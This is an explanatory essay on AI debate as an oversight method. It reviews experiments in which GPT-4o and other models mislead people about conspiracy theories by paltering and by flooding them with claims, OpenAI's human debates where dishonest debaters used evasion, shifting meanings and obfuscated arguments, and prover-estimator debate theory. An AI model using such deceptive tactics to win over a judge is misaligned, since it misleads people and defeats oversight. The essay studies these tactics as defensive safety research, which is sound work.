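Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, and neither of the small differences in the table's first two rows is statistically significant. The standard safeguards made little difference, because the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Participants did not seem to notice that the misleading AI was arguing the weaker case. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory. They had chosen theories they found partly credible,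 so the misleading AI was often agreeing with them.

The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by no more than 8.8 points with any model. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking may have the advantage when truthful and misleading bots compete online. But a debate judge only has to decide which answer to believe, and on average the two cases changed belief by about the same amount.

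### Misleading people with true statements

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but barely changed its success in refuting them. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's.

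Most of what the AI told people in those conversations was true. It misled them by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or combining true statements to imply something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Paltering weakens the one-flaw rule, since an opponent looking for a false claim may not find one. The opponent has to supply the missing context instead, which can take longer, as in Kovařík and Carey's model of debaters who state only true facts. Irving and colleagues want judges to punish misleading statements as well as false ones, but the judge then has to recognise that a true statement is misleading.

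GPT-5.2, another model in the fourth experiment, mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that favours the truth under pressure from a user. But this depends on the model correctly identifying what is true and acting on it, and an overseer who could rely on both would have much less need for a debate.

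Training a model to persuade may make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. Training a debater to win also rewards persuasion, but a debater has an opponent who can expose its errors.

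### The force of many claims

The number of claims matters too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated a policy position before and after a text conversation with either a debater or an AI, without knowing which.

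The AI changed attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

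Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while differences in the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This is close to a measurement of the Gish gallop. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

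These figures don't prove that extra claims cause extra persuasion, because the limit also changed the AI's speed and the length of its replies. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by providing information. The result seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where shortening the replies didn't detectably weaken their effect. But *Just the Facts* only halved the replies, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues cut them by four-fifths, which may have left too little room for the decisive facts.

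When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about the lasting influence of a single conversation, but it does little to help a debate judge, who decides while the effect is at its strongest.

### Whether being right helps an AI persuader

If true answers are easier to argue for, an honest debater has an advantage before anyone refutes anything. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI models with people paid to persuade, as both tried to steer participants towards correct or incorrect answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 misled participants more effectively than the human persuaders did, reducing accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points respectively compared with a control group. The models' advantage over people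 was less consistent when they argued for correct answers, where DeepSeek v3 did no better than the humans.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that being right helped human persuaders more than it helped language models. This may be because people find deliberate deception difficult. If language models don't, experiments with human debaters may overstate how much being right would help an AI debater.

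The same paper warns that the truth may have little advantage if models are not biased towards it, for example because they cannot learn it from existing training data. This could easily happen on the new research questions people want to use debate for. The 2024 chatbot drew on decades of writing about the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination, but nobody has written rebuttals to a result that an AI system has just produced.

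### What AI makes cheaper

AI can refute false claims with little human effort. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 95,707 claims that other models had made in their first three experiments. One person would have needed about seven years of full-time work to check them at the rate of Fan and colleagues' online workers, who took 8.8 minutes per claim. The same experiments show that AI can also make falsehoods easy to produce and persuasive.

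These two changes can leave Brandolini's ratio unchanged. In the earlier Gish gallop example, a false claim took 10 seconds to make and 100 seconds to refute. If AI does both a thousand times faster, an honest side with equal time can still answer only a tenth of the claims. The ratio falls only if AI speeds up refutation more than lying. That is plausible when the rebuttal already exists somewhere, but doubtful when someone has to discover it.

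The judge still reads no faster than before. The unrestricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Fan and colleagues' workers would have needed nearly five and a half hours to check them. A debate can address this by limiting words instead of seconds and giving the debaters computing time between turns. The honest side can then do research without using up any of its word limit, and only the length of its refutation matters. In Schmid and Betsch's sample script, the reply was one and a half times as long as the false case, a much smaller disadvantage than Brandolini's factor of ten.

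### Why one-sided conversations do not settle the matter

Most of these experiments measure how far a speaker can move a listener when nobody replies. The outcome of a debate also depends on how much of each case survives the other side's attack. Suppose a truthful system and a misleading one can each move a judge 12 points when arguing alone. If each attack destroys half of the opposing case, the debate is a tie. If three-quarters of the truthful case survives and only a quarter of the misleading one, the truthful system wins by 9 points to 3. If those fractions are swapped, the misleading system wins by the same score. Testing each system alone would give the same results in all three cases.

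An opponent would also change which falsehoods are useful to a debater. Gemini 3 Pro could fill its conversations with false claims because no one challenged them. Under the one-flaw rule, an able opponent would need to expose only one. A system trained in debates would have reason to replace such claims with paltering (misleading with true statements) or with errors that are hard to find. The false claims in these conversations are therefore a poor guide to the lies an honest AI debater would face.

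Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had each participant talk to a misleading AI and then a truthful one. After the first AI promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% in the first conversation and fell to 10% in the second. In the first experiment, the correction on average reduced belief by 19.2 points and left participants 5.8 points below where they had started.

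The correction seems to have worked better here than in the warehouse fire experiments, where corrected claims kept some influence. Participants finished below their starting point, but they had also learned new reasons to reject the theory, so the false case may still have had some influence. People who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting point. The gap between the two groups, about 6 points in this experiment and nearly 10 in the second, could be the continued influence effect. The comparison is rough, since the correction dealt with specific false claims while the other conversation argued against the whole theory.

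The truthful AI also had the advantage of speaking last, to participants who already knew that the other AI had lied. In a debate, the liar can defend its claims and accuse the honest side of lying, and the judge has to work out whom to believe. A fairer test would let both systems reply, vary which one speaks last, and not tell the listener which one is honest. Experiments with two AI debaters and a human judge come closer to these conditions.

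## OpenAI's physics debates of 2019 and 2020

Language models could not argue well enough in 2018 to test debate on hard questions, so OpenAI used human debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the work from late 2019 in *Writeup* (2020), and Barnes and Christiano reported the later work in December 2020. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. The team hoped that if some set of rules could make the physicist honest anyway, similar rules would work on an AI system that knows more than its overseer.

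One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader must decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and adds the same amount of water when it melts.

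The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, even though the debaters understood the answer well. It also avoided questions that one simple argument could settle. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because nobody on the team could easily explain why a slinky behaves as it does, even though videos showed the behavior.

The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate. A much smaller advantage for honesty would be enough in principle, but the team set a high target because it wanted lying to be at a clear, systematic disadvantage, and because an effect that large can be detected without a big statistical study.

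### Debates in free text

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers judged the transcripts but rushed. The team then switched to very able and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably, so the central claim did not hold up in this form.

The two reports give few statistics for that finding, and neither gives a win rate. The team dropped its plan for large comparisons and mostly ran debates internally, changing the rules when a dishonest strategy worked. Elizabeth Barnes, one of the main researchers, told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in 2021 that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work.

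Dishonest debaters often got away with evasion. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand the question and asking one of their own. Others ignored objections or kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case, and judges struggled to track which objections had been answered.

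Barnes told Filan that a better reader would not solve this. Someone who knows no physics and hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to look into. But the debaters know which mistake is real, so the team looked for rules that would let the debaters' knowledge determine the debate's direction.

### Recursion on one claim

Under the new rules, the debaters write their cases at the same time. Each case contains two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each debater then has another 250 characters to object to the other's case. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. This repeats until the debaters have no objection left to dispute or reach a round limit. By then the dispute should be narrow enough for the judge to decide, and whoever wins the last round wins the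 debate.

When the rules picked a debater at random to choose which objection to pursue, a dishonest debater could keep steering back to the same question, so the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, reach the mistake, and recover the lost points by winning, while a dishonest debater who faces a sound case loses points each time without finding a mistake.

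The judge also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so compelling evidence that one had lied or misled decided the debate. The judge could treat as true any claim that both sides accepted. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors came to distrust both experts after one attacked the other. The instruction rules out that reaction, but the judge still had to work out which debater was honest.

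### True claims in a misleading frame

In many cases, the dishonest debater broke the physics problem down in the wrong way and then made statements that were each true but, within that breakdown, led to the wrong answer. This left the honest side with no false claim to attack. GPT-4o's paltering about conspiracy theories worked similarly.

Recursion does not help here, because the honest debater has to pick one claim to dispute and every claim is true. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to each round about which answer to the main question is better, given the answers to the smaller questions. The honest debater can choose that question for the next round and argue that the true statements do not support the conclusion. This lets the honest debater supply the missing context, but does not make the explanation shorter.

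The team also noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater only attacked the other side's case instead of presenting their own. Partly for this reason, they had both sides write their cases at the same time, so that neither could set the terms of the debate by speaking first.

### Words that change their meaning

Recursion created a new problem, because a debater defending one short claim can reinterpret it. In a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, one debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and water would spill out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but that does not make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they do not.

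The dishonest debater could respond to an attack on any part of the argument by switching to the meaning that made that part true. People call this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which a speaker makes a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged. Something similar happened when the press regulator excused *The Sunday Telegraph*'s claim about temperature records as hyperbole.

The ambiguity takes the dishonest debater no effort, but explaining it takes a lot of space. A sample reply from Barnes and colleagues uses 222 of the 250 characters that a debater has for objections in a round. They found that replies like this did not work reliably, and they expected them to work less well with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement. Judges could not simply rule against ambiguous debaters either, because honest debaters also say ambiguous things.

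The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment when the opponent made the statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument is being challenged, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it says that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, the honest debater can show that the water need not spill. If it says that the air was included, the honest debater can show that the displacement did not increase. If several copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the answers that a debater quotes.

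Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could rewind the debate to the point where the disputed words first appeared, settle their meaning and continue from there. This depended on good faith, because a losing debater could keep rewinding. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave no figures comparing debates with and without it.

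### Overconfident answers

Debates about probabilities needed a different correction. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge prefers the answer closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a score that measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater in this example gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, the debater loses nearly 0.09 points per claim, so overconfidence no longer helps.

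### What the new rules changed

Evasion, misleading frames and shifting meanings also make falsehoods laborious to refute in public. *The Spectator* could ignore Williamson's emails, but under the new rules a debater cannot escape an objection by ignoring it. Recursion keeps the debate on the disputed claim, and cross-examination relieves the judge of much of the work of clarifying it.

Barnes told Filan that debate had once seemed unpromising to her, given "how dismal political debate is". She came to think that political debate was weak evidence against it, because people had not tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth. She also doubted that politicians would agree to such rules, whereas an AI developer can impose them.

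The reports partly support her. They show that some low-effort tactics depend on the format and that changing the rules can counter them. But without win rates, we can't tell how often the honest side won after the rules changed, or whether the debates ever came close to the 90% target.

### The mistake that neither side can find

These changes did not fix one problem, which Barnes found while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where.

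The judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but only by weighing two whole arguments against each other. Debate is supposed to make this unnecessary by reducing the dispute to one small claim.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but it has so many steps that a random search is unlikely to find the few faulty ones.

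If an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, a debater who knows where the mistake is can lead the judge to it in about 10 halvings, since 2^10 is 1,024. Bob exposed Alice's false count of primes in the same way. A debater who has to guess at every halving finds the mistake only about 0.1% of the time, because the halvings end at one step out of 1,000. If the judge instead checks 20 steps chosen at random, the chance of finding it is 2%.

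The judge learns almost nothing from checks that find no mistake. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one mistake. A sound argument always passes 20 random checks, and the flawed one passes 98% of the time. After 20 clean checks, the judge should be only 50.5% confident that the argument is sound. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the mistake.

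The judge cannot reject all long arguments, because an honest debater may need one. A dishonest opponent can then claim that the argument must contain a mistake, without being able to say where. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument makes the same claim. If the judge accepts this claim without seeing the mistake, liars can defeat sound arguments, but if the judge requires debaters to point to the mistake, obfuscated arguments win.

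A robust argument is easier to trust. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 20 steps at random will catch at least one mistake about 88% of the time when it does fail. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may only be able to trust arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough for someone to find a single mistake. They believed that many important decisions cannot rest on either kind of argument.

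### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes whose factors nobody has published. Suppose the question is whether it has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater says yes, and supports this with a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, along with a proof that the test works.

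The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one to challenge could find the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The dishonest debater can also reply that the honest side's proof must contain a mistake too, in some unidentified step.

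Barnes and Christiano call the example simplistic and do not think it would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof. A judge could also learn to reject arguments that depend on problems like factoring.

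The physics arguments worried them more because they had no such giveaway. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. When the researchers broke some of these into trees of smaller claims, they reached about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. To rule for the honest side on the last claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

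A reader of the December report suggested holding a debate about whether an argument was suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may come from experience that a layperson lacks. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might distrust an argument because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. An expert can be right to trust such an instinct but unable to justify it to a judge step by step.

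### A different kind of asymmetry

With obfuscated arguments, as with Brandolini's law, a lie is easier to tell than to refute, but for a different reason. Williamson knew what was wrong with the article about ocean acidification, and much of the work was explaining it. The honest debater in Kovařík and Carey's model has the same difficulty. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument might need only a single sentence to refute it, but does not know what to say.

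Rules that shorten explanations therefore do not solve the problem. An obfuscated argument can succeed without a Gish gallop, even when each side makes only a few claims per round. The one-flaw rule does not help a debater who cannot find the flaw. Cross-examination can reveal what the opponent believes, but here the opponent does not know where the mistake is either.

Recursion can widen the gap between the two debaters' work. An argument of a million steps takes about 20 halvings to reach a single step, only twice as many as an argument of a thousand. The dishonest debater has to write out only the claims along the path the debate follows, while the honest debater may need to search the whole argument to know which path to take. The ratio of honest to dishonest work can therefore grow with the length of the argument, unlike Brandolini's fixed factor of ten. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator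 Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which an efficient dishonest strategy forces the honest side to solve a problem that no feasible amount of computing could solve.

According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw. A draw is enough to remove the incentive to be honest.

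Developers could ask both sides to write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate human judges check every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that developers who have the resources to do this don't need a complicated debate. Debate was supposed to make checking every step unnecessary.

### How strong the evidence is

These results come from a handful of questions. In August 2020 Barnes advertised for people skilled in argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The questions were mostly a few of the harder physics puzzles, plus some probability puzzles. Screened online workers had five minutes to judge the final round. The December report gives no win rates from these tests.

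The team also did not systematically check whether other experts could find the mistakes in its obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team had "eyeballed" them and had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. She was pessimistic about the problem but did not think this evidence necessarily had to convince others.

The choice of puzzles may exaggerate the difficulty. The puzzles are counterintuitive, and someone who can solve one by a familiar method may be unable to judge a different method, as happened to Barnes with the pipes. A physicist who had practised on such questions for weeks might find the mistakes quickly. The debaters also had to settle everything by argument, although an experiment with an ice cube in a glass of water would have answered one of the questions within an hour.

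All the debaters were people, and nobody trained an AI system on the game. A model might be much better than a person at finding a mistake in a long argument, or much better at hiding one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and suggest that debates are likely to move towards it in some settings. I think this somewhat overstates the evidence. OpenAI's team was looking for dishonest strategies that worked, so its success shows that such strategies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Google DeepMind has since trained AI debaters on mathematics tasks (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

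Still, failures with human debaters are more informative than successes would have been. If people can beat the rules by lying, a more capable AI system probably can too, but an AI might also beat rules that human liars could not. The problem remained open after 2020. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called it an area of active research, and later protocols try to remove the need for the honest debater to find the mistake.

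## Debate protocols that limit the honest side's work

The proof behind the 2018 proposal gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so it could not show that an honest debater with limited computing power can win. Obfuscated arguments made this a serious gap. Theorists responded by adding a limit on the honest side's work to the definition of a successful debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require that the honest debater be able to win in a limited number of computing steps, even against an opponent with no such limit. They describe this as a formal version of the idea that it should be "easier to tell the truth than to lie". In slides for a 2024 conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this idea as a challenge that a protocol has to meet, in nearly the same words as the original central claim.

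Debate theorists compare the work of refuting a claim with the work of finding the right answer honestly, rather than with the work of making the claim, as Brandolini did. A liar may still do almost no work, but this does no harm if the honest side can do its own work and wins.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The theory treats a task as a list of steps, some of which call for human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, drop any with clear flaws in their methods, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgement. The debaters predict that judgement from what they have learned about people, while the judge can ask real people.

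In the simplest protocol, Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is about 20 million for a task of a million steps. The number of questions people have to answer doesn't grow with the length of the task. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins.

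If Alice lies in an argument with a million steps, an honest Bob has to find only one mistake, so she can't overwhelm him with a Gish gallop. When Alice is honest and Bob is lying, she has to do far more work than he does because he can name any step at random, but she wins when the judge finds that the step is sound.

People do not always agree, so a second protocol has Alice state probabilities. In the caffeine example, she might say there is a 75% chance a person would call a certain study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

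Small errors in many probabilities can add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem for this version assumes a limit on their effect. If every human judgement in the task shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* points, where *K* is a fixed number. Under this assumption, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates. Developers can raise that figure by repeating the debate and taking the majority result, though getting from 60% to 99% takes about 130 repeats.

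The number of human judgements now grows with the square of *K* but still doesn't depend on the length of the task. With *K* equal to 1, however, the protocol's formulas require about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. A practical version would presumably use far fewer samples and give a weaker guarantee.

The most important restriction is that Alice must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. This rules out obfuscated arguments, since an honest Bob can check everything she has written. But it gives up much of what made debate attractive. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a computer program. In a recursive debate, the opponent might say that one function returns a wrong value. The argument could then narrow to a single call to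 a library, and then to which version of the library the company uses, which a person can quickly look up. In doubly-efficient debate, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before the debate began.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate brings recursion back but removes the honest opponent's duty to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The debate then runs as follows:

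1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims that together support her answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth or falsehood might go together.
4. Alice is rewarded if she correctly predicted that Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low, compared with what his new probabilities imply. She loses points if she got the direction wrong.
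5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the question for the next round.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities, and the same scoring applies.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She also receives a small starting reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older game, Bob had to pick one to challenge and would usually pick a true one. Now he can consistently say that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, that exactly one is false, and that the conclusion is therefore certainly false. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, his figures would have implied a 35% chance that all ten were true, and Alice could have exploited the contradiction.

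Alice must now choose a subclaim on which Bob is wrong. Suppose she picks one at random, says that Bob's 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. She gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 90% is too high does no better. She has no starting reward either, because Bob correctly gave her conclusion no chance, so the obfuscated argument earns her nothing even though Bob never found the mistake.

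If Alice knew which subclaim was false, she could choose it every time and gain 0.9. A commenter raised this case after the protocol's release. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. He expected that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob could not defend against.

The main theorem has one part for an honest Alice and one for an honest Bob. An honest Alice can secure a positive average reward against any Bob, whatever his computing power, if she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable, a condition explained below. For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, some Bob can hold her average reward to roughly the level justified by her share of correct answers. Both parts concern average rewards, so they don't guarantee that the judge identifies the honest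 side in every debate. Training on these rewards should lead towards an Alice who nearly always answers correctly.

Bob does more work than Alice, and the ratio rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, Bob needs a probability for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of true and false. One factor in the formula for his work is about 84 million times larger with ten subclaims than with two. Alice therefore has to divide a problem into only a few parts at a time.

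The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure cannot be run, so developers have to hope that training finds a similar Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

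### Conclusions that survive small errors

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts cannot cause a large error about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ (rho). If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, even if the errors fall in the most damaging pattern.

The number of errors needed to overturn a conclusion depends on how the conclusion combines its parts. A 90-step proof fails if any one step is wrong. If 60 of 90 studies found a drug effective, at least 15 of those 60 must be wrong before the favourable studies lose their majority.

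| Largest chance that any one part is wrong | Largest chance that "most studies found it effective" is wrong | Largest chance that "all 90 steps are right" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 4% | 90% |

The first conclusion has a ρ of 4, which is also the value Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority of studies. The second has a ρ of 90.

Stability protects an honest Alice when Bob denies a true conclusion. If she defends the proof, he can say that each step is 99% likely to be right but that the whole proof has only a 10% chance of being right. These figures are consistent, and whichever step she picks, he is wrong by only one percentage point, so he loses almost nothing. If she instead defends the conclusion about the studies, he can give it a 10% chance only by putting the chance of error at 22.5% or more for at least one study. Alice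 can choose that study, and Bob loses much more because his error there is much larger.

In prover-estimator debate, doubt about one experiment does little harm to the scientists' case if their conclusion does not depend on that experiment. This eases the one-flaw rule's problem with conclusions that rest on many imperfect studies, such as conclusions about ocean acidification.

Proofs and long chains of reasoning fare worse. Developers choose the value of ρ before the debate, and a higher value admits more fragile arguments but shrinks the reward for honesty. Suppose a debate has five rounds, each dividing a claim into ten parts. At a ρ of 4, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal about who is honest. Arguments in which all ten parts must hold in every round need a ρ of 10, which raises the number to about 100,000. The whole argument has that many smallest parts,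 so debate saves no work over checking them all.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Bob's estimates could depend on whether earlier subclaims were true, and an error in the definition of stability undermined the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors of the revised paper of July 2026. The new definition limits errors in the overall probability of each part. The earlier theorem on doubly-efficient debate with varying human judgements is less likely to contain such an error, because there is also a version of its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

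### Whether this changes the view of obfuscated arguments

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version to other researchers. Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in OpenAI's physics debates, replied that the technical work impressed her, but she did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the full paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it. The July 2026 version keeps that title, although its abstract describes only a way to "mitigate" the problem.

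Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes why. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should update significantly, unless they had already understood that the problem only stops honest arguments from winning. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her original question was how to accept honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved her examples.

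Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. He added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he wanted more debates with human participants and datasets designed to expose the problem. Barnes asked for well-trained judges and a standard that requires debate to find the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline.

So the dispute is mainly about how many true answers the protocol would lose, rather than about the theorem. Barnes wrote that the loss might be small if obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most questions, or if debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She acknowledged that her honest debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find things an AI system could know without having such an argument.

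Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they have not shown how often stable arguments exist. They say that many independent pieces of evidence are enough to construct one, but ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Pfau proposed a test in which two debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses another, and only the debaters can see the proof. The honest debater may know the answer at a glance, but it is unclear what independent evidence for it would look like.

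This is partial progress on the central claim. The protocol can stop a liar from winning with a mistake that nobody can find, but it does so by also rejecting some true answers. These seem likely to include Barnes's physics arguments, which have dozens of steps and require near certainty.

### How little the judge has to read

The third result concerns the judge's effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits, or yes-or-no symbols, the judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

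Alice writes down the result of every elementary two-input operation in a computation. Bob gives the address of one result that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, the result and its two inputs, which are one bit each. If the computation has a billion operations, the address takes 30 bits, so the judge reads 33 bits in all.

When the answer depends on every part of the question, no protocol can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places next, so 20 readings can reach only about a million places. A judge who reads fewer cannot take account of every bit in a million-bit question. Choosing at random where to look would reduce the number of readings by at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every question debate can answer efficiently, the number of readings the judge needs grows no faster than this with the question's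 length.

This is far less work than ordinary fact-checking takes. But the judge in the theorem only has to confirm that a simple logical operation on bits gives the right result, while a person may need a long time to understand one step of an argument about physics.

The theorem again assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it limits the judge's work but not the honest side's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether the judge's work stays this low when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

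| Protocol | Honest side's work | Dishonest side's power | Judge's work | Main conditions |
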